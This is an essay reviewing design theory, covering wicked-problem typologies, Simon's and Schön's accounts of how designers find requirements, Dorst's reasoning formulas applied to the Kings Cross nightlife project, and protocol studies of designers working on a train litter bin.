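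Many scholars no longer classify problems as either wicked or tame. In *Wicked and less wicked problems*, Alford and Head (2017) propose a typology of problems that differ in how wicked they are, and suggest which kinds of collaboration suit which types. Claudio Lazo, Andrea Kerstens and Angela Greco, who work at the Dutch research organisation TNO, have since reviewed 25 typologies. In TNO's *Beyond 'wicked problems'* (2026), they recommend drawing up a "fingerprint" of each problem instead of labelling it. They mainly measure system complexity (the number of parts, feedback loops and delayed effects) and stakeholder divergence (differences in values, interests, knowledge and power).

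ANZSOG's *Beyond wickedness in policy problems* (2026), which summarises this work for public servants, applies the scheme to the COVID-19 pandemic. Delivering food to vulnerable people during a lockdown scored low on both complexity and contentiousness. Allocating hospital resources was complex but not very contentious, so modelling could help. Rules on remote work were contentious but involved a simpler system. A strategy for the pandemic's effects on mental health was both complex and contentious. Calling the whole pandemic a wicked problem would give no reason to treat these four tasks differently.

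*Position: AI Must Become Planet-Centered* (2026) uses the ten properties as a diagnostic. On this account, a problem is wicked to the extent that it has them, and it becomes more wicked as it becomes more closely connected with other social and ecological systems. *Interpreting the Distinction between Wicked and Tame Problems* argues that wicked and tame are types of difficulty rather than degrees, and that they are found in how people perceive and respond to a problem. The distinction is useful because a chess problem can be very hard without being even slightly wicked. But a project can still contain both types of difficulty in different proportions, and a measure of complexity alone won't separate them.

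The best-known refinement is the "super wicked" problem. Writing about climate change in 2012, Kelly Levin and colleagues added four features: time is running out, the people causing the problem are also trying to solve it, no strong central authority exists, and policies discount the future too heavily. These features are good reasons to expect governments to act too late, but they have little to do with whether anyone can state the problem in advance. For example, a government might adopt a precise limit on emissions and still miss it for all four reasons.

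### Excuses and paralysis

Some critics think the label "wicked" does practical harm. Lazo, Kerstens and Greco warn that people who misclassify a problem may choose a remedy that is too simple or too elaborate, or fail to decide at all. A minister might also call a problem unsolvable to excuse having neglected it.

Rittel and Webber gave planners no such excuse, since under their tenth property planners have no right to be wrong. But as Head observes, they did not clearly explain how to do the job better, and a reader could easily come away discouraged. Alford and Head propose that we stop asking governments to "solve" such problems and judge governments by whether they make progress or manage the problem better. Head (2022), in *After half a century of 'wicked' policy problems*, again argues for better management. This is sensible as long as somebody says what progress would look like, because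 otherwise a government can describe almost anything as better management.

A different objection, from the policy theorist Carol Bacchi (2018) in *troubling wicked problems*, is that people who call obesity or climate change a wicked problem take the problem as given and stop asking how governments and experts came to define it that way. This is a fair criticism of much later use of the term, but it applies less to Rittel and Webber, whose ninth property concerns the choice among explanations of a problem. Pesch and Vermaas (2020), in *The Wickedness of Rittel and Webber's Dilemmas*, similarly found that public administration scholars had adopted the term but paid hardly any attention to the planning dilemmas behind it.

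### The claim that survives

Property 1 is defensible only in a narrower form. People working on a planning or design problem may not discover everything they will judge a solution by until they have a particular solution in view, so they have a reason to keep the problem statement open to revision as they work. This claim doesn't require a sharp line between wicked and tame problems, or between social policy and science, and people can still write down as much as possible at the start.

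The amount of revision to expect will vary by project. A city resurfacing a road for the third time will probably learn little about what it wants from the contractor's plans. It may learn a great deal from plans for its first tunnel, so it would be unwise to sign a contract that forbids changes to the requirements. If the engineers discover the problem of the fumes, they will have to take it back to the council, because the council never decided how much clean air near the shafts is worth.

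## Is design a search for solutions or a conversation with the situation?

An architect who starts work on a house does not yet know everything the house will have to do. Herbert Simon and Donald Schön, whose accounts of designing became the two main rivals in the field, agreed on this but disagreed about where the missing requirements come from. Simon thought the architect mostly retrieves them from her memory, her handbooks and the people she consults. Schön, a philosopher who studied how professionals work, thought she partly creates them by trying something and finding out what she thinks of the result.

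### Simon's six criteria

Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, asked whether problems like designing a house are beyond the methods of artificial intelligence. People usually defined such problems only by what they lack, much as a UFO is a flying object that nobody can explain. He therefore began with the well-structured kind. He thought a formal definition impossible, and said that a problem is well structured to the extent that it has some or all of these features:

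1. There is a definite test for any proposed solution, and a mechanical way of applying it.
2. The solver can represent the starting state, the goal, and every other state she might reach or consider on the way.
3. She can represent the legal moves, and also moves that she might consider without knowing whether they are legal.
4. She can represent anything she might learn about the problem.
5. If the problem involves acting on the world, her representation predicts the effects of every action with complete accuracy.
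6. All this takes only a practicable amount of computation and search.

The last feature makes the others depend on the solver, since a search that is practical for one machine may be hopeless for another. The represented states and moves make up what Simon calls a "problem space."

Proving a theorem in formal logic can fail the fourth criterion, even though it looks like a perfect example because a machine can check the proof. A mathematician who gets stuck may borrow an analogy from another proof, or step outside the logical system and reason about it. If she can bring in these resources whenever they occur to her, nobody has described in advance everything she might learn. Simon thought that what people call ingenuity generally means breaking this criterion.

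Chess also fails the first and fifth. A best move exists in principle, but no player can work it out, so a chess program picks the move with the highest approximate score. That score is only a prediction of what will happen on the real board, where the opponent makes unexpected moves and nobody can take a move back. Choosing one move may be a well-structured problem, but playing a whole game is not, because the player has to keep redefining the problem.

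Simon's view of chess as ill-structured is compatible with Rittel and Webber's view of it as tame. They were thinking of its settled test of success, while he was thinking of how little of the game a player can foresee. His category of ill-structured problems therefore covers two kinds of change. A chess player keeps revising her picture of the position while her goal stays the same, but a designer may also revise her goal, and only this second kind of change makes a brief out of date.

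### How the architect designs a house

Unless the architect uses a standard plan, designing a house meets almost none of the criteria. At the start she has no definite test for a good design. Nobody could list all the structures she might consider, from an A-frame to a geodesic dome, or all the possible materials, which for Simon included ice and camel hides. Her drawings and models predict the finished building imperfectly. For example, Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs often leaked, which he presumably did not intend.

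In Simon's example, the architect begins with the little the client has told her, such as the size of the family and a budget. Thinking about the task reminds her of other things to settle early, like the lot and the number of storeys. She divides the house into a floor plan and a structure, then the structure into supports, roofing, outer walls and utilities, and eventually works down to the heating.

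At this point she remembers, or finds in a handbook, requirements that nobody mentioned at the start. The heating should keep the house at 70 degrees when it is −5 outside, a difference of 75 degrees. If each square foot of wall loses 0.1 units of heat per hour for every degree of difference, then 2,000 square feet lose 75 × 0.1 × 2,000 = 15,000 units an hour. The heating has to replace that much for the walls alone. She now has a small, well-structured problem, with a required heat output and a list of furnaces that might provide it.

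Simon modelled this process with two components. One solves the small problem currently in hand. The other, a "noticing and evoking mechanism", recognises familiar features in the current problem or the drawings, retrieves related knowledge from memory, and adds new constraints, subgoals and sources of ideas. It can interrupt the first component at any time. Like Rittel, Simon had given up the idea that designers finish stating the problem before they start solving it.

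He thought the architect would gain little by collecting all the relevant knowledge at the outset, because she can use only a small amount at once and would still have to find the right item at the right moment. But when she works piecemeal, a later decision can undo an earlier one, and the finished house may violate a requirement that she satisfied months earlier and has since forgotten. She will also end up with a different house if she designs the façade before the floor plan than if she starts with the floor plan.

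To show that this was realistic, Simon quoted Sir Oswyn Murray's account, about fifty years old by then, of how the British navy designed a battleship. The naval chiefs asked for a certain speed, range and armour. The constructors sketched a hull, then called in the engineers, then the experts on guns, torpedoes and signals, until some fourteen departments had added their requirements. These specialists supplied what an architect would recall from memory. Near the end, the departments usually found that the ship could not meet all the requirements, and they met to agree on compromises. Simon says that designers may then sacrifice some criteria for others, but he does not explain how they should choose.

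Simon concluded that the boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems is vague, and that perhaps only the amount of potentially relevant knowledge separates them. In his view, artificial intelligence would need much larger memories but no new kind of process. People had objected that the real work lies in giving a problem its structure, and that solving it afterwards is routine. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell had replied that in that case only the first of several similar tasks would be a problem, since its structure would carry over to the rest. This is a good reply where the structure carries over, as from one equation to the next. It works less well for an architect whose next client wants something quite different. Simon also granted that much of the effort in problem solving goes into structuring.

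Simon's argument also relies heavily on the noticing mechanism, which Dorst points out in *The Problem of Design Problems* that Simon left unspecified. Retrieving the rule about 70 degrees is easy for someone already thinking about heating. Noticing that a particular staircase will be a nuisance to a particular family is much harder, and Simon doesn't explain how an architect does it.

### Schön's objection

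In *From Technical Rationality to Reflection-in-Action*, a chapter of *The Reflective Practitioner*, Schön (1983) attacked what he called technical rationality, the view that professionals apply scientific knowledge to choose the best means to an agreed end. This view suits a doctor who recognises a case of measles. But professionals often face a confusing situation in which nobody has yet fixed the end, and they have to define a problem before they can apply any technique. They do this by naming the things they will attend to and framing the context in which they will do so. Once planners have decided what road to build, they can use known methods to build it well, but if the road unexpectedly destroys a neighbourhood, they face a confusing situation again.

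Schön thought Simon's science of design started too late, after someone had already extracted a clear problem from a messy situation. His example, taken from Simon's earlier book *The Sciences of the Artificial*, is the problem of choosing a diet. Given the price p of each food, the solver chooses the quantity x of each to minimize the total cost, p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + …. The diet must contain no more than 2,000 calories a day, provide enough vitamins and minerals, and include rutabaga at most once a week. A computer can easily solve this problem, but someone has already decided to minimize cost and to ignore boredom, apart from the limit on rutabaga.

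Even a diet problem may change as someone tries to solve it. In the 1950s the mathematician George Dantzig, who devised the standard method for such calculations, used a computer to plan a diet for himself. He later recalled that its first answer called for 500 gallons of vinegar. He struck out vinegar, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day, so he had to limit those too. The story fits Schön's view that people revise a problem when they see what follows from it. Simon could answer that Dantzig had always known nobody can drink that much vinegar, and was only reminded of it when he saw the menu.

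Schön wanted to describe the skill that technical rationality leaves out. Professionals know more than they can put into words, and much of the time they act without stopping to think. When something surprises them, they may think about what they are doing while still doing it, as jazz musicians do when they adjust to one another. Schön called this reflection-in-action, and illustrated it with an experiment by the psychologists Bärbel Inhelder and Annette Karmiloff-Smith. Children tried to balance blocks on a metal bar, and some of the blocks had a weight in one end. Nearly all the six- and seven-year-olds placed every block at its midpoint. When the weighted ones fell, some children placed them at the midpoint again, more carefully, and finally declared them impossible to balance. Others, mostly aged seven or eight, began to move the blocks off centre, at first only those that were obviously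 weighted.

These older children revised a theory as they worked. But their goal was always to balance the block, so the experiment doesn't show anyone revising a goal. Simon's account easily covers revising a theory. He described a robot that corrects its picture of the world whenever an action has an effect it did not predict.

### Quist and Petra

Schön's best-known design example, from later in the same book, comes closer to showing a changed goal. Petra, an architecture student, is designing an elementary school for a sloping site. She has grouped the classrooms into L-shapes, but she can't make the building fit the slope. Her teacher, Quist, lays tracing paper over her drawings and sketches. He advises her to impose a geometry, even an arbitrary one, on the awkward site, because she can break it open later. As he draws the L-shapes stepping down the hill, the changes of level turn out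 to be about five feet, which creates child-sized nooks. A gallery that Petra had treated as minor begins to look like one of the plan's main features.

Schön called this a conversation with the situation. Quist makes a move, and the situation "talks back", meaning that the move has consequences he did not intend and now has to judge. He likes the nooks, so he keeps them and works out what else they allow. The problem was how to fit a shape to a slope, and it is now how to make good use of the places where the levels change.

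Simon's terms describe the session equally well. Quist remembers from other projects that an awkward site needs a firm geometry. Placing each L-shape on the slope is a small, well-structured problem. When the sketch shows a five-foot step, Quist recognises a child-sized space and recalls a use for it. Nothing he or Petra does in the session rules out this description.

The two accounts differ over why the nooks count in the design's favour, given that nobody had asked for them. In Simon's account, Quist already valued such places and the drawing reminded him of this. In Schön's account, he formed a judgment about this school when he saw the drawing, and that judgment gave the project a new aim. A single lesson in which an experienced teacher demonstrates to a student can't settle which account is right.

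### Does the objection reach Simon's paper?

Schön extended his criticism in "The Design Process", a chapter of *Varieties of Thinking* (Howard, 1990). Simon had compared problem solving to finding a way through a maze, whose paths exist before anyone enters it. Schön objected that in real design, "running the maze changes the maze". Parts of a design also change one another's significance, as one new note can change a whole melody, so a designer cannot generate the parts independently and judge each by a fixed test.

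Both the maze and the diet come from *The Sciences of the Artificial*. Simon had already allowed the maze to change in his 1973 paper. He describes an architect whose current problem space contains goals and constraints as well as possible moves, with new ones continually added from memory, instructions and the outside world. Schön was only half right that Simon takes the problem as given, because Simon's designer does get her goals from elsewhere, but gradually.

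Schön's account of where goals come from is not entirely consistent. In the chapter for Howard, he describes reformers who had patients released from mental hospitals because they saw the hospitals as artificial places that cut patients off from their natural communities. The communities' caring networks sometimes failed to appear. Through such failures, he writes, we discover "values we did not know we held until we violated them". If people already held these values, the values were in memory all along, which is Simon's view.

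Schön has a stronger case when he writes about metaphor. People who call social services "fragmented" are comparing them, perhaps without noticing, to a broken bowl, which obviously needs mending. If they said instead that the services had grown up and become independent, putting them back together would no longer seem an obvious goal. The goal here depends on the description, and it is hard to see what stored requirement anybody could have retrieved. Dorst complains that Schön never explained how people make frames or what makes one good. This is a little unfair, because the chapter suggests that frames come from metaphors and that a good frame lets the designer take in more and more of the situation. But Schön admitted that nobody had an adequate theory of how designers form such structures.

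### What studies of designers can settle

*Comparing paradigms for describing design activity* (Dorst and Dijkhuis, 1995) examines how well the two accounts describe the industrial design process, and especially which is closer to designing as designers experience it. Dorst continued the comparison in his doctoral thesis and came to think that each account suits a different part of the work. Simon's describes designers well when they are establishing facts and meeting fixed requirements. Schön's works better when they have to impose their own interpretation on an unclear problem, particularly in the early, conceptual phase. Most projects contain some of both, along with a part that the designer may decide purely by taste.

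This division is sensible, but it shows which vocabulary better describes a session, not how the designer came up with the ideas. Dorst also found that designers make their goals and reasons explicit when they have to justify them to clients or keep a team together. A transcript of a team meeting may therefore look like rational problem solving mainly because colleagues need arguments they can follow.

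Schön's theory is hard to test. Roozenburg and Dorst, in *Describing Design as a Reflective Practice*, found his idea of framing useful for describing conceptual design, but denied that reflection-in-action is a radical alternative to older models of problem solving. They also judged that "taken as an empirical theory" his account is "weak and fuzzy". That judgment is fair, since a researcher could call almost any design session a conversation. Simon's 1973 account is also hard to test, because someone can always say that a new requirement came from memory or from the world.

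In *The Structure of Design Problem Spaces* (1992), Vinod Goel and Peter Pirolli worked largely within Simon's framework to compare people designing in architecture, mechanical engineering and instructional design with people solving logic and number puzzles. The designers did far more to structure their problems. They used personal standards to judge a design and decide when to stop, and they divided the work into parts that continued to affect one another. Visser's *Design* (2009) also proposes that design differs from other kinds of thinking, though it takes different forms in different situations. These differences are evidence against treating the design of a house as just a larger puzzle, but they don't refute Simon. He expected architects to do a great deal of structuring and claimed only that they need no new kind of mental process to do it.

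A better test would examine people's standards as well as their transcripts. Researchers could ask the teachers and parents of a planned school to list everything they want from it, helping them with checklists, specialists and visits to other schools, and then show them several designs. If seeing the designs led people to mention only things that thorough prompting also brings up, that would support Simon's account. If people still added new criteria, or dropped some they had insisted on, that would favour Schön's.

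The researchers could also show two groups the same designs in opposite orders and compare what each group wanted. A difference alone would prove little, because the drawings each group saw first may have brought different memories to mind. The researchers would also have to show each group the other's list. If the groups then agreed, they had probably just been reminded of different things. If they still wanted different schools, the order in which they saw the designs had helped to form their standards.

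On either account, the brief is incomplete when the work begins, but the client should respond differently in each case. If the missing requirements are in somebody's memory, she can leave much of the search to specialists, as the naval chiefs did with their fourteen departments. If she will form some of her standards only when she sees the drawings, she has to look at the drawings herself while there is still time to change them.

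## How do designers reason when they know only the value they want?

Kees Dorst, who had compared Simon's and Schön's accounts of designing in his doctoral thesis, later tried to write the designer's reasoning as a formula. He presented it in *The core of 'design thinking' and its application* (Dorst, 2011):

WHAT + HOW leads to RESULT

WHAT is a thing, HOW is the working principle by which it acts, and RESULT is what somebody observes. Dorst writes VALUE in place of RESULT when somebody wants the result but doesn't have it yet. Kinds of reasoning differ in which of these terms the reasoner knows at the start.

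### Four kinds of reasoning

In *The Nature of Design Thinking*, an earlier version from 2010, Dorst uses astronomy to illustrate deduction and induction. An astronomer who knows which stars are in the sky and the laws that govern their movement can use deduction to predict where they will be. If she knows the stars and has recorded their movements, she can use induction to propose the laws.

In abduction, a designer reasons back from the value she wants to the thing that would produce it. In what Dorst calls abduction-1, she also knows the working principle and has to find only the thing. In abduction-2, she knows only the value, so she has to find both the thing and the working principle.

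| Reasoning | WHAT | HOW | RESULT or VALUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | known | known | ? |
| Induction | known | ? | known |
| Abduction-1 | ? | known | known |
| Abduction-2 | ? | ? | known |

Abduction-2 is difficult because the designer can't judge a thing without knowing how it is supposed to work, and can't judge a principle without something to apply it to. Dorst observed that students guess at both almost at random and look for a pair that matches. Experienced designers propose a frame instead. In terms of the formula, a frame is a claim of this form: if we see the situation as X and use principle Y, we get value Z. The designer now has a principle to work with, at least provisionally, and can look for a thing that applies it. If she finds none that produces the value, she tries another frame. (Other researchers may mean something else by the word, since Kelly and Gero, in *Reviewing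 the concept of design frames towards a cognitive model*, found three distinct definitions in use.)

### The festival in Kings Cross

Dorst's best-known case is Kings Cross, a small entertainment district in Sydney. In 2009 the City of Sydney asked the Designing Out Crime research centre, whose founding director was Dorst, to look into alcohol-related violence there. In *There no such thing as 'strategic design'*, Dorst and Watson put the crowd at 10,000 to 20,000 young people every Friday and Saturday night. The authorities had responded with more police and tighter restrictions on businesses. In Dorst's terms, the VALUE was less violence, the HOW was to deter and control likely offenders, and the WHAT was police patrols and licence conditions. As long as officials accepted that HOW, they were doing abduction-1 and could only look for further means of control.

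The designers proposed seeing Kings Cross as a music festival. Festivals also gather large numbers of drunk people in one place, but they have more amenities and fewer violent incidents, according to Apolitical's *Sydney — Reframing violent crime*. The team took two working principles from this comparison, "distraction" and "extraction", which roughly mean giving people something to do and making it easy for them to leave. Their frame was that if they saw the district as a festival and kept people occupied and moving, nights there would be safer.

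They then needed a WHAT. The University of Technology Sydney's *Designing Out Crime* (2018) lists the proposals, including night buses, managed taxi ranks, a first aid tent, free water, portable toilets and guides on the street. Light projections would draw people away from congested spots, and a phone app would show transport, food and club queues.

Induction and deduction also have a place in the project. Someone who notices that festivals with good amenities have fewer fights, and concludes that the amenities are the reason, is using induction. Someone who predicts that extra buses will leave fewer people stranded is using deduction.

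It is hard to tell how much the festival measures reduced violence. Dorst and Watson report that one measure, a programme of staffed safe spaces, helped more than 50,000 people in its first three years. But the programme began in December 2014, ten months after the state government introduced "lockout laws" that stopped people entering venues after a certain hour. Either the laws or the programme could have caused a later fall in assaults. The fullest accounts also come from the people and the university that ran the project.

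### Is this abduction?

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce introduced abduction in 1901 as a kind of guessing. He wrote that it "merely suggests that something may be". Tow Center's *A Different Kind of Reasoning for a Different Kind of Problem* gives the example of someone who finds her bicycle wet and guesses that it has rained. She knows a rule (rain wets bicycles) and a result (a wet bicycle), and infers a possible cause, though a neighbour with a hose would also explain the result.

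In 1976 the design theorist Lionel March argued that this is the main kind of reasoning in design. His designer starts from the characteristics she wants and uses her knowledge of what is possible to propose a design. Norbert Roozenburg replied in 1993 that the usual pattern of abduction requires a rule that an innovative designer doesn't yet have. If p is a cause and q is a result, the two patterns are:

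- Explanatory abduction: we know that p leads to q, and we observe q, so perhaps p.
- Innovative abduction: we want q, so we look for a rule that some p leads to q, and then adopt that p.

Dorst's abduction-2 is the innovative pattern. Roozenburg illustrated it by imagining a world in which nobody has made a kettle. The designer wants boiling water. She arrives at the rule that water will boil in a metal hemisphere with an opening at the top if the hemisphere is placed on a burner, and this leads her to the kettle itself.

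Kroll and Koskela (2015), in *On Abduction in Design*, doubt that she could get there in one step. She needs the idea of heating the bottom of a container so that the heat passes into the water before she can ask what shape and material would do this well. They describe design as two innovative abductions, from function to concept and from concept to form. They think students go wrong by jumping straight from function to form, not by guessing at random.

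They have a similar objection to Dorst. In his account, the designer switches to abduction-1 once the frame has supplied a principle, but abduction-1 requires a known rule about what puts that principle into effect. Someone who has only just thought of heating a container from below has no such rule. This criticism is good for the first kettle but weaker for Kings Cross, because festival organisers already knew that buses and first aid tents worked. Once the designers had thought of the comparison with a festival, they could choose many of their measures from those already in use.

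It can also be argued that designers don't use abduction at all. Peirce's reasoner wants to explain something that has happened, and an explanation such as "it rained" is either true or false. A designer wants to bring something about, and several different kettles may all be good. March himself warned against confusing a scientist's hypothesis with a designer's proposal. The boundaries between types of reasoning are also unclear. Dorst calls framing a form of induction, while Kroll and Koskela point out that Peirce would have called it abduction, because it works back from consequences. They add that philosophers have no agreed definition of induction. They also cite Ullah and colleagues, who concluded that conceiving a creative idea is more complex than abduction because it depends on the designer having a compelling reason to pursue that idea.

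The innovative pattern explains little, which matters more than what it is called. Its only premise is that somebody wants q, which is no reason to prefer one p to another. The pattern describes what the designer knew at the start and what she had at the end, but not how she thought of the result. Kroll and Koskela deliberately leave aside where ideas come from. They also suspect that nobody invented the metal kettle this way. Ceramic kettles came first, so somebody probably just changed the material.

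### Does the value stay fixed?

All these formulas treat the value as known before the reasoning starts, and this often seems to be true. *How cultural knowledge shapes design thinking* applied Dorst's scheme to 16 episodes from recordings of designers and found that in most of them the designers knew what value they wanted and were looking for the thing and the principle. But an episode from the middle of a project may begin with a known value only because the team settled on one earlier.

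Dorst has also described a project that began without a specified value. Hansen, Dorst and Andreasen (2009), in *Problem Formulation as a Discursive Design Activity*, studied ten teams of first-semester students in Denmark whose brief was to improve an outdoor fruit market in Copenhagen. The brief did not say what was wrong with the market. The sellers wanted shelter and protection from theft, the fire brigade wanted access for its engines, and the lord mayor might have liked a landmark. Each team had to decide which need to serve. Hansen and colleagues considered the mayor's wish unproductive for students, because it pointed towards hiring a famous designer. They were choosing among values partly by the designs each would lead to, which reverses the order in the formula.

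Goals can also change after designing has begun. In one of Kroll and Koskela's examples, engineers want to slow down sensors dropped from an aircraft. They think of a small parachute, but its cords may tangle. A rigid pyramid has no cords but can't be packed compactly, so they turn to a folding frame like an umbrella's, which proves costly and unreliable. The engineers want slower sensors throughout, but compact packing becomes an issue only when they consider the pyramid. Each new goal comes from evaluating an idea, a step that Kroll and Koskela leave out of their account of abduction.

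In Kings Cross, the overall purpose seems to have changed. University of Technology Sydney quotes Suzie Matthews, who managed the council's work on the late-night economy, as saying that the council went from asking "how do we fix alcohol-related violence?" to asking "how can we transform our city at night?" These questions set different goals, since a city could transform its nights and still have as many assaults as before.

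Two people who both say they want "safety" may frame the problem differently, and the test of whether they share a target is whether they would make the same choice if they agreed on the facts. Suppose everyone agrees that lockouts would cut assaults by 40 per cent and close half the venues, while festival measures would cut assaults by 25 per cent and close none. Someone who adopted the festival frame purely to reduce assaults should now choose the lockouts. If she still prefers the festival measures, she is aiming at something besides fewer assaults.

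Whether the lockout laws succeeded depends on the aim they are judged by. According to The Conversation's *Designer nights out*, the laws reduced violence in the inner city, but many venues closed, and residents of other suburbs feared that the trouble had moved to them. Dorst and Watson count 176 closures and say the laws killed the nightlife. The laws therefore met the aim of reducing inner-city violence, but they at best half met the designers' own aim, which This is Design Thinking's *City of Sidney > Kings Cross* (2016) gives as a safer environment that also kept partygoers happy.

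A follower of Simon could reply that the council had always wanted a lively district, and hadn't mentioned it because nobody was threatening to close the bars. If so, the council had stated its value incompletely rather than changed it. That may well be right, but either way, a designer who started from "less alcohol-related violence" would have had the wrong VALUE in her formula.

Another defence is to state the value more abstractly, but a value general enough to survive any change of frame will usually be too general to show which design is better. "A good city at night" covers both of the council's questions, so it could stay fixed while the frame changed. However, supporters of the lockouts wanted a good city at night too.

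"Helpfulness" has the same difficulty. One team may think of a computer assistant as a reference desk, and another as a tutor. When a pupil asks for the answer to a homework problem, the reference desk gives it to her and the tutor gives her a hint. If the teams disagree only because they expect different effects on her learning, evidence could resolve the disagreement. But they may agree that the answer saves her ten minutes and that the hint prepares her better for the next problem, and still disagree about which reply was more helpful, because they are using the same word for different goals.

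### Checking the new goal against the old one

A designer who changes the goal may solve their own version of the problem and leave the client's unsolved. Vermaas, Dorst and Thurgood (2015) call this goal reformulation failure in *Framing in Design*. The mirrors in the elevator story would be an example if the tenants really needed a shorter wait.

Dorst's later work with Rodger Watson, *Pragmatism, design and public sector innovation* (2022), includes a check against this. It describes a public library that vandals kept attacking. The council cleaned off graffiti, sometimes more than once a day, and put grilles on the windows. After a break-in and a serious fire, it hired a guard, who felt so threatened that he began bringing a dog. Here the VALUE was protection, the HOW was standard crime prevention, and the WHAT was grilles, shutters and guards.

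In a workshop, a crime prevention practitioner temporarily set aside the goal of protecting a library and looked for themes that mattered to residents, shopkeepers, library staff and others. She settled on pride and ownership as the new value. The principle was to get local people involved with the site through events that suited their cultures. The things that would put this principle into practice were markets, an outdoor cinema and a new collection of books and media. The participants then returned to the original goal and concluded that these measures would also protect the library.

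Watson and Dorst say that this goes beyond design abduction, because it suspends the value as well. They are not entirely consistent about what replaces it, since they give the outcome of the new frame once as protection and once as pride and ownership. The markets might make people proud of the library while somebody still smashed its windows every week. If the council then called the project a failure, protection would have been the value all along, and pride would have been part of the HOW. If the council was content, it would have acquired a new value. The check relied on judgment rather than a count of broken windows. Watson and Kaldor first reported the exercise in *Designing with Crime Prevention* (2015), and their workshop had seven practitioners.

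Dorst had noticed the possibility earlier. His 2010 paper includes a formula with all three terms unknown, for an organisation whose usual way of working has stopped producing value. The fault may lie in its product, its working principle or its frame, or the organisation may have misread what people value. But he kept the value fixed in his account of ordinary design.

### Designing for behaviour

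When designers set out to change what people do, they often write the VALUE as a behaviour. Khadilkar and Cash (2020), in *Discerning Behavioural Design*, interviewed practitioners about six such projects at four Danish consultancies. The teams defined their goals as behaviours to bring about or prevent, not as products. In some projects, they adopted a behavioural goal only after seeing how much depended on behaviour. A target such as "people use the new system instead of the old one" is easy to check, but meeting it doesn't show whether using the new system is good for anyone.

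Cash, Gonçalves and Dorst (2023), in *Method in their madness*, distinguish the behaviour from the value. Their fictional designer, Sarah, has a brief to promote good sleeping habits in young children, and the value she wants is an uninterrupted night for children and parents. She thinks of helping children not to be afraid of the dark. This idea starts as a possible solution, then becomes a problem itself when she asks how to do it. Cash and colleagues assign the HOW to the problem space and the WHAT to the solution space. On this account, problem and solution can co-evolve for a long time while the value stays the same, so evidence of co-evolution does not necessarily show that designers change the value they want.

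Dorst and Watson give a harder example from a later project in Kings Cross. The designers concluded that groups of young men fought partly by choice, to establish a hierarchy. They reframed the violence as competition and proposed urban sports as another way to compete. The city still wanted fewer fights, but the design would work only if it also gave the young men something they wanted. Dorst's formula includes only one value, but here the city and the young men each had their own. Dorst and Watson report that the men were quite happy to compete in less harmful ways, but give no figures.

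## What have studies of designers at work found?

Dorst's formulas set out what a designer knows before and after she has an idea, but not how often designers change their view of the problem as they work, or whether doing so helps them design better. To find out, researchers have to watch designers at work. They mostly use protocol studies, in which they record designers thinking aloud or talking in a team, cut the recording into short statements, and sort the statements into categories.

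### A litter bin for a train

Dorst and Cross asked nine industrial designers, with between five and twenty years' experience, to design a litter disposal system for a new Dutch train. Each worked alone for two and a half hours, as an outside consultant to a small manufacturer of plastic bins that hoped to impress the railway. An experimenter sat nearby with sheets of information, such as a survey of passengers, and handed one over whenever a designer asked about its subject.

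The researchers then redrew all nine designs in the same style and showed them to five judges, who taught design at Delft and practised it. The judges saw each design for fifteen seconds at a time. They scored it from 1 to 10 on creativity, aesthetics, technical aspects, ergonomics and business aspects, and then gave it an overall mark. Their overall marks agreed reasonably well, with an alpha coefficient of 0.71 (perfect agreement would give 1). Designs that scored well on creativity mostly did well overall, but designer 8's design came second for creativity (6.8) and last overall (3.4).

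The nine designers interpreted the job differently. Some began by deciding whether to start afresh or improve the existing bin, while others began by deciding whether to prioritise the interests of the manufacturer, the railway, the passengers or the cleaners. The brief mentioned all four groups without ranking them.

Designer 3 went furthest in redefining the assignment. After 26 minutes he thought of replacing the bins with a hole in the floor of the train, and asked whether this was outside the assignment. He said he liked to manipulate assignments because they were often too narrow. Then he realised that the train already had a waste system in its toilets. He asked how they worked, was shocked to learn that they emptied straight onto the track, and decided to change that too. He began to sketch a container that would suck in and compress litter, and asked to talk to the railway about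 his interpretation of the job. The judges gave his design the highest score for creativity (7.6) and the second-highest overall mark (6.6).

Nobody had asked designer 3 for better toilets. An idea for a solution either gave him this aim or reminded him of it, and in both cases it made his job larger than the one in the brief. He also seems to have recognised that he could not enlarge the job on his own authority.

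Designer 4, who got the highest overall mark (7.0), changed his task for more ordinary reasons. He noticed that a litter "system" would have to include emptying the bins and added that to the task, but later removed it and kept the existing method. He also gave up the idea of building the bin into a seat because he was short of time. Some changes to a designer's problem are due to lack of time and have little to do with what the designer learned from working on solutions.

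### The newspaper idea

The information sheets mentioned newspapers in several places. Newspapers made up 40 per cent of the bins' contents, passengers left them on the luggage racks, cleaners complained about collecting them, and the railway was thinking about recycling. All nine designers put these facts together and decided to collect newspapers separately. They all thought the idea was original and expected it to beat their competitors, but all 21 students who had tackled the same brief in an earlier study had thought of it too.

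Dorst and Cross describe such episodes in a notation that they took from a computer model of design. P(t) is the problem space at time t, and S(t) is the solution space at the same time. In simplified form, the newspaper idea runs:

P(t) → S(t) → P(t+1) → S(t+1)

At P(t), the designer must design a bin for all kinds of litter, and sees that newspapers cause much of the trouble. S(t) is the idea of keeping newspapers out of the bin. At P(t+1), she has to decide where passengers should leave newspapers and where they should leave the remaining litter. S(t+1) is a revised design. Some designers added a newspaper holder to the bin, and another put a rack on the end wall of each compartment. Dorst and Cross's own diagram has finer steps, because they count the discovery of the facts about newspapers as a change in the problem and separate having the idea from developing it.

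This example illustrates co-evolution well, but it is a weak case of a problem that nobody could have stated in advance. The experimenters had written the relevant facts on the sheets, so someone who read every sheet before sketching could have listed "deal with the newspapers" as a requirement. The example is better evidence that designers can badly misjudge how original their ideas are.

### Starting from the problem or from a solution

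Kruger and Cross (2006), in *Solution driven versus problem driven design*, reanalysed the same nine sessions. They sorted the designers' statements into eight activities, such as gathering data, identifying requirements and generating solutions, and grouped the designers by how they divided their attention. Solution-driven designers skimmed the brief and put most of their effort into generating ideas. Problem-driven designers concentrated on understanding the assignment. Two designers relied heavily on what they knew from similar jobs, and 39 per cent of one designer's recorded statements were about gathering information.

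| Strategy | Designers | Overall quality | Creativity | Requirements identified | Solution ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem driven | 3 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 36 | 32 |
| Solution driven | 3 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 41 | 38 |
| Information driven | 1 | 5.4 | 3.4 | 46 | 14 |
| Knowledge driven | 2 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 37 | 26 |

The solution-driven designers averaged highest for creativity and lowest for overall quality. Kruger and Cross concluded that problem-driven designers achieved the best balance of the two, although they had expected these designers to be uncreative.

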